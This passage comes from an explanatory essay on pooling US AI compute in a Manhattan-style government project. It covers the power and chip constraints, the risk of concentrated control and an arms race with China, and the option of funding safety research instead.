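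Private companies have therefore done much of what the government's money was supposed to do, and a project started today would offer mainly consolidation.

Power is the weakest part of the estimate. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, assuming that hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year and runs at 40% utilisation. But a site needs enough power to run all its machines at once, which would raise the total to about 18.5 GW, almost as much as the 99 large sites in Epoch's database can draw combined. A real project would have to spread its work over many sites, which would make a single training run harder.

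They also suggested that the government could use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby power stations, but the Act has not authorised requisitioning since 1953.

Berg and Ho acknowledge two further problems. A war over Taiwan, one of the most likely reasons to start such a project, could prevent Nvidia from supplying the chips. Very large runs also need experiments and trial runs that take time no matter how many machines are available.

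The US government has not pooled private compute since then. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in his order, but it mainly connects the Energy Department's own supercomputers and data for scientific research.

### Concentrated power and an arms race

A single project would give whoever ran it control over the strongest AI systems and over which companies could still train their own. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, warned in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that even President Biden's reporting rules would make the executive branch "a gatekeeper for AI". The group doubted that AI had much to do with national defence, partly because no model could yet match a gold medallist at the Mathematical Olympiad. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard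 in July 2025, so that part of its argument is out of date, but the worry about a gatekeeper has become more serious as models have improved.

The treatment of Anthropic gives some grounds for that worry, although the two courts that ruled on it reached opposite conclusions. Officials who controlled a pooled project could do far more harm to a company they disliked, because they could leave it with no machines.

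Five companies already own most compute, and voters choose none of their executives, so a public body with strict limits could be more accountable. Those limits, including end dates, appeals and reports to Congress, would have to exist first. In *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, Rozenshtein argues that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or a company, should set the rules for military AI. Congress settled who would control the Manhattan Project's atomic weapons only in August 1946, a year after the United States had used them.

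An arms race is another danger. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China into hostile countermeasures. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Such a project would be hard to hide, since it would displace thousands of customers and need enormous amounts of power. China could respond by pooling its own compute, stealing the model or sabotaging data centres. A lead of about a year might not be worth that risk, especially if spies could shorten it. Soviet spies obtained the design of the first plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949.

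Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected a government project to protect models better from theft, and thought a secure lead would give the United States time to slow down and make its systems safe. Pooling compute might also end the race between American developers. But a government that had pooled compute because it feared China might be the least willing to use its lead to slow down. Neither side has much evidence, because no country has tried such a project with AI.

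A government could direct compute to defence and safety research without pooling it. Both are underfunded because, as with the hospitals in the example, many of the people who benefit never pay. A 5% share of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents, costing roughly $3.6 billion a year. The government could rent that much and let outside researchers and cyber defenders decide how to use it.

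Paying for safety research would be more suitable than compelling it. If officials ordered each developer to devote 5% of its machines to safety, the companies could label ordinary product testing as safety research, and few officials could tell the difference. An order under the DPA would also rest on the broad definition of national defence that Grabow wants to narrow.
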